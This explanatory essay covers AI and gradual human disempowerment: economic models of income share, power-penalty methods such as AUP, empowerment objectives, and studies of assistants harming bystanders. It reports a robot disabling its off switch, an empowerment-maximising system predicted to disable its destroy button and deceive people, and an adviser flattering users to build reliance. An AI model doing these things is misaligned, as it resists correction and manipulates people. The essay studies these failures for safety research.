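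Fixing one problem can cause another. If wages disappeared and the government paid everyone an income, people could still buy coffee, but they would then depend on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

The historical pattern is suggestive, but institutions can serve people for reasons other than needing them. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, so good institutions can survive such revenues if they are in place first. But Norway also taxes its citizens heavily and still needs them to work, and no country has yet tried doing without its people's work and taxes altogether.

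### Aristocrats who lost power but not comfort

Matthew Barnett replied to *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the world is not zero-sum. People might likewise grow richer while AI systems grew richer still. Barnett also thinks AI systems may matter morally, so a larger role for them could be good. This affects whether a human loss would be worth accepting, but not whether it would happen.

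He was asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better, and he answered that they would still own things. Retired people live on savings and investments without working. And the law protects each person's property, even though everyone else could easily overpower that person.

The comparison shows that a group can lose relative power without becoming poor. A duke in 1900 had less power over his tenants and over Parliament than his great-grandfather had, but in some ways he had more power to do things. He could cross the country by train, for example.

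David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws a different lesson from the same history: owning a great deal at the start did not secure a share of what came next. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth. Kings, who had once had absolute power, became figureheads.

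A small difference in returns can have the same effect. Suppose people own 90 units of wealth and earn 3 per cent a year on it, while AI systems own 10 units and earn 6 per cent, and both reinvest everything. After a hundred years people have about 1,730 units, nineteen times what they started with, and AI systems have about 3,390. People's share has fallen from 90 per cent to about a third, although nobody took anything from them.

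People's safety with that third would depend on who upholds the law. The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats wanted secure property too, and changing the rules to rob a duke could have put their own factories at risk. AI systems might protect human property for the same reason if they used the same courts as humans to settle disputes with each other. If they had another way to settle those disputes, they could stop protecting human property and lose little. Another participant in the forum discussion asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a law that kept humans out of their habitats.

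*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a less comfortable comparison, with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of their artists can now make more elaborate work than before and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. These peoples also lost most of their land, much of it taken by force. The English aristocracy is a better guide where new wealth comes from things people can produce and the stronger side obeys the law.

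### Absolute and relative loss

Restrepo uses a growth model to show how workers could keep their wages while losing nearly all of their share of income. He assumes that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with compute, and that compute grows without limit. People might still do some work because automating it would take too much compute.

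He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as live performance, does not. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because otherwise the part left to people would hold back everything else. It may leave some supplementary work to people. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

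Output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all the workers, and A is the output per unit of compute. Workers earn the value of the compute they save. People in supplementary jobs can't earn more than that, because a higher wage would make it worthwhile to automate their jobs.

Suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom 10 units of compute could replace, and A is 1.

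| Compute | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The workers can buy as much in the last row as in the first, but their share has fallen from half to a hundredth, and in the limit it falls to zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a town without AI, they could produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much where they are. In a competitive market, they are paid what they add.

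This result is about total wages, so individual workers can still lose. A translator may earn a high wage while no program can do the hardest part of her job. Once a program can do it, her wage drops to the cost of running that program. If compute is the limiting factor, total wages rise steadily throughout the transition. If new algorithms are the limiting factor, wages can jump or fall suddenly, but the total never drops below its starting level.

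The proof also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. A town without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for the land it needs. Restrepo replies that combined wages and rents would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But the people who work may not be the people who own land.

Suppose that before AGI each worker earned 6 and each hectare of land brought in 4 in rent, and that after AGI the wage is 3 and the rent is 9. With one hectare per worker, combined income from work and land rises from 10 to 12 per worker. A worker who owns a hectare gains 2, but a worker who owns no land loses half her income.

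In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) describe his predictions as applying to a world with abundant computing resources, not to the next few years. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a diagram, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Steady wages are therefore one of several possible results, depending on what is scarce.

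### If political influence follows income

Workers in Restrepo's model keep their wages because he assumes competitive markets, in which nobody uses force or gets the rules changed. That assumption is harder to defend if a group's political influence depends on its share of income.

Suppose workers and the owners of compute each spend 1 per cent of their income on lobbying. In the first row of the table each group spends 10, but by the last row the owners spend 990 while the workers still spend 10. The workers can buy as much as before in shops, but they will probably lose a dispute over whether a river should supply a town or a data centre. If they lose the water, their relative loss becomes an absolute one. The proof that wages can't fall no longer applies, because it assumes that neither group can change the rules at the other's expense.

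Influence need not follow income so closely. Each voter gets one vote whatever their income, and retired people keep a good deal of influence although few employers need them. They may be a special case, since other voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. How closely influence follows income would depend partly on rules about lobbying and campaign money, which a country could tighten while workers still had enough influence to make that happen.

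The workers' share is also different from humanity's share. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will go on owning capital by default, and that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to people. In the last row of the table, 99 per cent of income would then go to human owners of capital. There might be very few of them, and they would gain most of what workers lost. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns widely. That would help people who don't own capital, but they would then depend on the government for their share.

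Humanity's share could fall if AI systems owned property. Salib and Goldstein propose giving them such rights in the hope of keeping the peace, but the rights would also let AI systems save, invest and eventually own more than people do. AI systems could also gain influence without owning anything, if owners let them decide how to invest and stopped checking their decisions.

### Signs that an AI gain will cost people

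None of these signs proves that people will lose power, but each is a reason to look more closely at who might.

- The AI system needs something that people also need, and its use is growing faster than the supply.
- People who give something up during a shortage won't be able to get it back when the shortage ends.
- The system is taking over a decision that won't come up for review soon.
- Paying or feeding people uses up whatever the system is shortest of.
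- The system could take what people own at little cost to itself, or soon will be able to.
- The institution using the system no longer needs the affected people's work, taxes or cooperation, and they have no vote or court that could make up for it.
- People's share of income or property is falling, and money decides who gets the things that can't grow.

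## Designing AI systems that preserve or increase human power

Suppose the council checks its permit system against these signs and finds two. The office no longer needs its planners, and the contract runs for fifteen years. The supplier offers to rebuild the system. The council could ask for one that gains as little power as possible, treating any gain as a warning that somebody may be losing power. Or it could ask for one whose goal is to increase what people can do, even if the system also gains power.

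Limiting an AI system's power makes sense when people and the system compete for a fixed resource, such as the water in a valley's only river, but it would hinder the system in finding a cure for cancer. An *empowerment objective*, which rewards an AI system for increasing what people are able to do, lets the system's own power grow too. This makes sense only if power is variable-sum, because otherwise the system could increase people's power only by giving up its own. The objective also requires a good measure of human power, whereas a limit requires only a measure of the AI system's power.

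### Limiting the system's own power

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes making AI models averse to power. Before an agent began a task, other models would predict what kinds of power the task required and how much, and designers could penalise the agent for gaining more than that. The proposal is meant to keep power-seeking models with the wrong goals from permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith describes the danger as people ending up disempowered relative to the systems they have built. By that standard, people lose power whenever AI systems gain power that people don't match, so limiting those gains protects people directly.

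*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is a method for limiting an AI system's effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed it in *Conservative Agency* (2019) because designers often give an AI system slightly the wrong goal. A factory robot might break expensive equipment before anyone notices the mistake, and correcting its goal won't repair the equipment. They wanted the robot to do its task while keeping its ability to pursue a range of other goals roughly unchanged. They reasoned that the robot's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, even when the goals seem unrelated, so this would often preserve its ability to pursue the right goal before anyone knew what that goal was. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later presented the same work as part of an answer to power-seeking.

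The designers give the robot its main goal and a set of extra goals. For each extra goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could collect for that goal in the long run if it took action a in state s. The method compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = main reward − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total value the robot could achieve on the extra goals if it did nothing now. The number λ sets how much the penalty matters.

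Suppose the robot has three extra goals, and doing nothing leaves it with scores of 4, 3 and 3. Picking up a set of master keys would change these to 6, 3 and 1. The penalty is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and the scale is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. With λ at 0.67, the default in the tests, the robot's reward falls by 0.67 × 4/10, or about 0.27. It will pick up the keys only if they add more than that to its reward from the main task.

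The robot receives the same penalty for gaining 2 points as for losing 2. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage the robot from avoiding being switched off. If someone is about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything. Hiding would preserve all its abilities, which counts as a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty that covered only losses would not apply to hiding.

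They tested the method with random extra goals in five small grid worlds. The robot had to do a task without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
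| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, comparing with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, comparing with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Whether a penalty for side effects works as intended depends heavily on what the robot compares the world with. Consider a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If it is penalized for any difference from a world in which it never acted, the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

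A simpler version that looked only one step ahead also failed the off-switch test. If the only extra goal gives 1 point for every step the robot stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points at the discount rate in these tests. Waiting a step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch then. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1 point. The version that passed looked nine steps ahead, far enough to include the robot being switched off.

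As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases, no matter which one the designers want.

The method does not measure what people can do, though. The robot avoided the person because bumping into him would have changed its own scores, which depended on everything in the grid, including him. Outside the grid, a change in the system's abilities may not show whether people have lost any of theirs. A permit system that stops giving reasons for its refusals may keep all its abilities while applicants lose some of theirs. If the office lets its last planner go while the system does nothing, the penalty is zero. And a system that sells a cancer cure and becomes rich is penalized for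 its new wealth, although the patients can do more than before.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the idea beyond grid worlds. It replaces the robot's abilities with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalises actions whose scores differ greatly from those of a cautious default. Because AUP gave designers no principled way to set λ, the method also adjusts it during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. This makes the method more practical, but it accounts for human power only if some of the overseers' scores measure it.

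### Measuring a person's control in bits

Empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of influence that Shah and colleagues used in their pendulum experiment, dates from 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it. Put exactly, it is how much an observer who saw only the result could learn about which action the agent took, if the agent chose its actions to make that amount as large as possible:

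Empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between action and result

A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite of what she intended one time in ten, an observer who sees the light learns less about what she did, and her empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits.

AI researchers have proposed using this measure in opposite ways. In 2016, as Turner and colleagues report, Dario Amodei and others considered *minimising* an AI system's own empowerment, reasoning that a system with more control tends to have larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how designers encode the system's actions. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that stop robots harming or disobeying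 people. Work in this line has aimed to make AI systems *increase* the empowerment of the person they serve.

Empowerment is hard to calculate. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, mention that later researchers have used substitutes, such as how widely the results would vary if the agent acted at random. They also object that empowerment does not involve goals. Suppose a woman has two unlabelled buttons, one that opens a door and one that starts a heater. Her empowerment is 1 bit whether or not she knows which button is which, so a system that maximised it would have no reason to label them.

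### Counting the goals a person could reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, in which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham developed their approach further, starts from the goals people might have. A goal can be any condition of the world, such as the baker's garage being open for business. The AI system considers a wide range of possible goals, without knowing or guessing which ones people actually have, and uses a model of how each person would act if she had each one. The model includes her mistakes, habits and what she expects others to do.

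For each goal, the system calculates C, the person's chance of attaining it, with a small reduction for delay:

C = 1 if she has already attained the goal; otherwise C = γ × the expected value of C one step later

If a permit takes two steps and the baker has a 90 per cent chance of getting it, her score for that goal with γ at 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.88.

The system then combines these scores into the person's individual power, I, in bits:

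I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all her possible goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than chancy ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, where each coin decides between two different outcomes, can give any one of the four outcomes a probability of ½, so her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If she has no influence and chance picks one of the four outcomes, her power is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If she could pick any of the four herself, it would be 2 bits. This symmetry is one of their reasons for choosing 2 as the exponent.

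### Combining the power of many people

If a system simply added up everyone's bits, it could raise the total by making one person enormously powerful. Heitzig and Potham instead lay down conditions that a combined score should satisfy. Among other things, it should treat people alike, rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, and stay the same if someone with unlimited power joins the group. Together with some technical conditions, these lead to a formula for P, the combined power of everyone at a given moment:

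P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

The number ξ sets how strongly the score protects people with little power. When ξ is 1 and every option is certain, the score is minus the logarithm of a sum in which each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals that person can attain.

| First person | Second person | Total bits | Sum inside the logarithm | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
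| 2 bits (4 goals) | 2 bits (4 goals) | 4 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 bits (16 goals) | 1 bit (2 goals) | 5 | 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625 | about 0.83 |
| 10 bits (1,024 goals) | 1 bit (2 goals) | 11 | 1/1,024 + 1/2 ≈ 0.501 | just under 1 |
| 3 bits (8 goals) | 2 bits (4 goals) | 5 | 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375 | about 1.42 |

A system that moved these two people from the first row to the second would raise their total from 4 bits to 5 but lower P from 1 to about 0.83. No gain for the first person could make up for the second person's loss, because her 1/2 alone keeps P below 1. In the last row the total is also 5 bits, but P rises because neither person has lost power.

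P still allows a system to reduce one person's options in order to increase another's. Heitzig and Potham calculate that when people have many options, the system can take one option from a person if it gives at least two to someone who has the same number, or at least five to someone who has twice as many. For example, it could take one option from a person with 100 and give five to a person with 200.

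P is a measure for comparing outcomes for a fixed group of people. If a third person with 2 bits joined the pair in the first row, the sum would rise to 0.75 and P would fall to about 0.42, although nobody had lost power. If one of the original pair died and the system stopped counting her, P would rise from 1 to 2, so the designers would have to keep counting her as a person with no power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that applying the measure very widely would raise difficult questions about who counts and how to compare populations of different sizes.

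### When a person's last choice is safe

Someone with 1 bit of power can reliably choose between two outcomes. If she loses that bit, she has no choice. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in their 2025 paper so that no gain in power for one other person who already had at least 1 bit could outweigh this loss.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* extends this to larger groups. Suppose k other people each start with 1 bit. Taking one person's last bit can't raise P, however much the k others gain, provided that

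k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 1, k can be only 1, so the protection can fail when there are two other people. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, or two goals each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If one person loses all choice while the other two go from two goals to five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so P rises.

Setting ξ to 10 would protect her last choice against gains to 1,023 others, and setting it to 33 would protect it against gains to everyone else alive. But a high ξ makes P depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power. If ξ is 10 and one person has 1 bit while a hundred others have 2 bits each, raising that person to 1.1 bits would add more to P than giving the others unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but think they can defend it as a form of minimal individual rights.

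It is weaker than an ordinary right because it depends on what others start with. Suppose one person has 1 bit, another has none, and ξ is 1. Taking away the first person's only choice and giving the second person 2 bits lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.25, so P rises, even though a right to one's last choice would forbid this exchange.

### What such a system would probably do

The system's actual objective, L, combines P over time and over uncertain futures:

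L = −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum over future times t of γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ

Here γ is the system's own discount rate, η sets how strongly it prefers steady power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it prefers certainty. Suppose two people will each have one year with 1 bit and one year with 2 bits. With ξ at 1, η at 2 and no discounting, the inner sum is 1.25 if their 1-bit years coincide and 1.125 if they don't. The lower sum gives the higher L, so the system would prefer to stagger the 1-bit years.

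In this design, the system maximises L only "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham expect any measure to miss some aspects of power, and a system that pushed an imperfect measure as high as possible might destroy whatever the measure left out.

They then work out what a system with this objective would do in simple situations. Some of the predictions would suit the permit office. Suppose an applicant must choose between two plans and presses the wrong button one time in ten. If the system acts on her first answer, her score for getting the plan she wants is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers differ, the score rises to about 0.96. Asking a second time lowers the score slightly, because the added delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. The system would therefore ask her to confirm once and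 then obey. It would also label its buttons and make binding promises about what each one does, since people can reach more of their goals if they know how the system will respond.

Another prediction is that the AI would avoid offering people too many options, though its limit would be high. For someone who picks the option she wants 95 per cent of the time when there are two, the paper's formula gives about 18 as the best number of options, even though she would then pick the one she wanted only a little over half the time. The gain in variety outweighs her mistakes even with ζ at 2. A council that cared more about people getting what they want would need a higher ζ.

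The system might also deceive people. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a three in four chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person's chance is one in three and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one in six chance. A person who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the system could get both to cooperate by falsely convincing each that the other will refuse. P would then be higher than if only one had cooperated. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people expect each other to do and what they will do.

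### Pausing and destroying the system

The two approaches differ most on shutdown. AUP penalises a robot for avoiding shutdown, while a system with an empowerment objective has a reason to keep running because people can do less without it.

Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI system with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button gives people an extra choice, which raises their power. But people lose the system's help temporarily if they press the pause button and permanently if they press the destroy button. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases the system would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. It would leave both working only if it estimated that people were very unlikely to destroy it.

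The system might also disable the pause button, and it would allow fewer interruptions the more people depended on it. In the paper's main numerical example, a person's power is 100 with the system's help and 90 without it, and the system allows pausing as long as it expects people to press the button less than about one time in eleven. If the person's power without help were 50 instead, the same formula would lower that threshold to about one time in a hundred.

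This is troubling for an institution like the planning office, which let go the people who knew how to do the work. Because the office depends on the system, the system would be valuable and, under this objective, worth protecting from people who might want to remove it. Heitzig and Potham could reply that destroying a useful system would reduce what people can do. But people also need to be able to remove a system whose calculations are wrong, and a system using those calculations would evaluate its own removal as a mistake.

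### A test with a key and a locked door

The published experiment covers only a small part of this. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated human and a robot in a small grid world. The human was trying to reach a green square behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot had no information about the green square. It treated every open cell as a possible human goal and was rewarded only for human power.

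The robot first learned how the human would act to pursue each possible goal. It then kept that model fixed while it learned which of its own actions would increase the human's power. The parameters were ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the human's way.

The last step is the most informative, because a robot told only to open the door could have stayed in the doorway. This one moved because standing there would have kept the human from reaching the cells beyond. So the objective can produce a sequence of helpful actions that no one specified, at least in a world this simple.

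The experiment does not test the harder predictions. It involved only one human, so the robot never had to weigh one person's power against another's and could not disempower a bystander by helping its user, as in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The robot had no pause button to disable, nothing to gain for itself, and an accurate model of a very simple human. Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept. They want independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail, and say it needs tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

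### When the system gains more than the people it helps

P has no term for the AI system's own power, so a system could raise P while becoming much more powerful than anyone it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research and tells people its findings. The system may gain more from its research than people do if it alone can understand some of the findings.

They work through a similar case with a row of boxes. Each box holds switches that control different things in the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of them, say 4 out of 10. Only the system can read the other 6. The system opens a box, hands the person the 4 readable switches and moves on, because handing over the rest would take time and wouldn't help anyone. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the system has 30. In this version the system never uses its switches, but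 it would flip them if the next box opened only after all the unreadable switches had been flipped.

In a footnote, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls it debatable whether a power-seeking system is a problem if human power grows along with its own. Someone might think it isn't because, in the boxes example, the person started with no switches and now has 20. She would have fewer if the designers had stopped the system from keeping any for itself. Her power has only increased in absolute terms, meaning what she can do without comparing her with the system.

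The reply is that people who can do more than before may still be dominated. The system could flip its 30 switches at any time, perhaps undoing whatever the person did with hers. Her score would hardly reflect this, because C depends on what the system will probably do, not on what else it could do. If the supplier changed the system's goal overnight, the switches would become dangerous even before the system flipped any of them.

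The binding promises offer a partial answer. The 2025 version models people as planning on the assumption that the system might take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gives the system a reason to rule out harmful actions, so that people can plan with more confidence. A promise it cannot break would also reduce its ability to interfere, which is what someone worried about domination wants. But the system makes such promises only where they increase its measure of human power, and it would still usually disable the destroy button, which may be people's last protection against it.

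Heitzig and Potham also say they did not study people's ability to influence each other's power. A mayor who used the permit system to reward allies and punish critics would have a kind of power that their measure does not treat separately. If critics lost options, their scores would fall, and the formula would give those losses extra weight. But if critics kept quiet to avoid punishment and kept their options, the measure might show no loss.

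### Power that people have only as a group

The measure is calculated from the power of individuals, so it can miss collective power. Suppose a thousand residents could get a flood wall built by campaigning together. Because the measure allows for the others having quite different goals, each resident's own chance of getting the wall might be 1 per cent, which the measure squares to get 0.0001. If each resident also has 16 certain options, losing the chance of a wall barely changes her power, from log₂(16.0001) to log₂(16). The town could lose its ability to protect itself from floods while P stayed practically the same.

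A footnote in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests also scoring the power of every group, defined by the goals its members could attain together, and basing P on those scores too, but the rest of the paper does not develop the idea. Even 20 people can form more than a million groups, so someone would have to decide which ones to count. As it stands, the design would therefore suit an AI system that helps people with their own affairs better than one that takes over a council's decisions, where much of what people stand to lose is their ability to act together.

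### Combining the two approaches

The council could combine the approaches. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could do an ordinary job on the condition that its actions never reduce long-term human power below its current level. Such a permit system would still try to process applications quickly, but it could not save time by removing appeals if the loss to applicants showed up in L. This approach relies less on the measure than a full empowerment objective does. Errors in the measure could still let harmful actions through, but the system would not search for ways to raise the score.

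They also propose having the system plan on the assumption that it might fail. If it assumes some chance of breaking down, it has a reason to avoid making people depend on it. If it assumes some chance of turning into a system that tries to reduce human power, then holding power that could hurt people lowers its score. The 30 spare switches would not lower the score in the original calculation, but here they would, by an amount that depends on how much damage the changed system could do with them.

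Penalizing an AI system for gaining power treats that power as a danger without assuming that every gain takes something from people. A system that learned to check building plans faster would incur a small penalty, while one that gained control of a town's water supply would incur a large one. The penalty would also depend on the probability of failure that the designers entered. Setting it too low would let the system keep control of the water supply, while setting it too high would make the system refuse useful work.

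## Checking whether people have lost power

Suppose the rebuilt permit system has been running for a year, and the council wants to know whether anyone has lost power. The council can't find out by counting permits, and asking the officials who use the system may not help either, because the people who lost the most might never use it. The city also can't rerun the year without the system for comparison. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation, where they can change the assistant and keep everything else the same.

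### Losses to people the system does not serve

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues built five-by-five grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal cell, and a new goal appears when they reach it. Walls and boxes can block their paths. The assistant can move the boxes, and its training rewards it only for helping the user.

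They trained some assistants with rewards for raising the user's empowerment, meaning her influence over where she would be three steps later, and others with rewards for helping her reach her particular goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander was worse off.

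| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant trained to empower the user did less harm when it could move any box, possibly because it had more ways to help her without getting in the bystander's way. The ability to freeze the bystander made a large difference only for the assistant that served the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated his movements as interference, so it froze him. The other assistant was trained on the assumption that he would move at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

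They also examined the layouts with the worst losses. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal itself for the rest of the run. In another, it arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

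This third case counts as a loss only when the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed him by accident. Compared with having no assistant, he lost nothing. Someone checking a real system also has to choose a baseline. If a permit system never helps tenants object to a demolition, they have lost power compared with having an officer who did help them, but not compared with having no help.

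Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Some moves raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant makes 20 more of these moves than a random one would, and each takes at least 0.3 bits from the bystander. He loses at least 6 bits from them, so if everything else the assistant does gives him back at most 4 bits, he ends up at least 2 bits worse off. The proof consists of adding up these gains and losses. The hard part in practice would be finding out how often a real system makes such moves.

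One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased his empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, which in these worlds means she reached her goals less often. That doesn't make power zero-sum here, because in one layout they describe, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The user had to give up some of the advantage she had gained at the bystander's expense.

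The percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders. They include any loss, however small, and the program that generated the layouts in the table boxed the user in at the start so that she would need help. The estimate of empowerment also covers only the next three steps and is calculated as if everyone moved at random, so it could miss an assistant that was about to block someone deliberately.

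The experiments show that an AI system and its user can both gain at a third person's expense, even if the system has no interest in harming that person. In the permit case, the users are the officials and the applicants. The third person might be a neighbour whom the planning officer used to phone before anyone built a wall outside his window. A survey of applicants' satisfaction would not include him.

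### How reliance on an adviser can grow

The user can also lose power, perhaps too slowly to notice. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University models an AI system that can only give advice. Some AI safety researchers have proposed confining powerful systems to answering questions, since the user can always ignore an answer. Oberman points out that how often she does so may change over time.

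He gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way by herself. The model represents her reliance by a number, ε, which is the fraction of the time that she does what the assistant tells her. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes from one round to the next:

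next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the assistant's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, a driver who starts with no reliance follows the assistant 10 per cent of the time after one round, 19 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three. If δ is 0.05 instead, her reliance levels off at two-thirds of the time.

Oberman measures a person's control by the outcome she can guarantee no matter what an adviser says. Suppose that each day she can do a hard task, which is worth 1 to her, or an easy task, which is worth 0. On her own, she would always choose the hard task. If she follows the adviser on 19 per cent of days, the worst possible adviser would send her to the easy task on those days, so she can guarantee an average of only 0.81 per day.

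Her guarantee falls to 0.81 even if the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task. She still gets 1 every day, but she would not if the adviser changed. This is a numerical version of Pettit's view that unused power over someone already reduces that person's freedom. By the same measure, a patient who nearly always follows an excellent doctor looks almost powerless. Oberman partly allows for this with an overall index of disempowerment, which credits the adviser for the help it actually provides and comes to zero for the kind adviser.

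An adviser might build reliance because of how its developer rewards it. In the model, the adviser earns approval from the user in each round, and people who rely on it more approve of it more. It can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that flatters the user and builds reliance. The flattering answer reduces approval now but increases it later.

Suppose that flattering her in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval but gains it 0.01 points in every later round, and that each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the later gains total about 0.097 points, which is less than the initial loss. In a conversation of 16 rounds, they total about 0.102 points, which is more. One extra round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy from honest help to flattery, even though it is rewarded in the same way.

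Oberman uses the model to compare three safeguards. One is to check before launch that people don't follow the system's advice much. This fails because the system's messages can later change how much they follow it. Another is a fixed limit on reliance, which something outside the conversation would have to enforce. That limits how much control a person can lose from then on, but it doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose the limit leaves a person with a 5 per cent chance of following the advice in each round, and the adviser keeps telling her to sign a contract that she can never cancel. After 50 rounds, the chance that she still hasn't signed is only about 8 per cent.

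The third safeguard is to wipe the system's memory and let her reliance return to zero between sessions. If sessions are short enough, building reliance is never worthwhile for the system. But this doesn't undo past decisions either, and users would lose the convenience of a system that remembers them.

These results are proofs about a model, and Oberman has no data on how quickly real people come to rely on advice. His model also leaves out people who use advice without obeying it, such as a driver who guesses from the suggested route that there is traffic ahead and picks a third road. It assumes that a person's wants don't change and that she never gets worse at managing alone. The last assumption is the most doubtful one for the planning office, which let its experienced staff go. Oberman says that neither a limit on reliance nor a memory wipe would restore lost skills.

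### Signs of lost control in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence that people had lost power. It used about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, so the company was partly studying its own product. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations.

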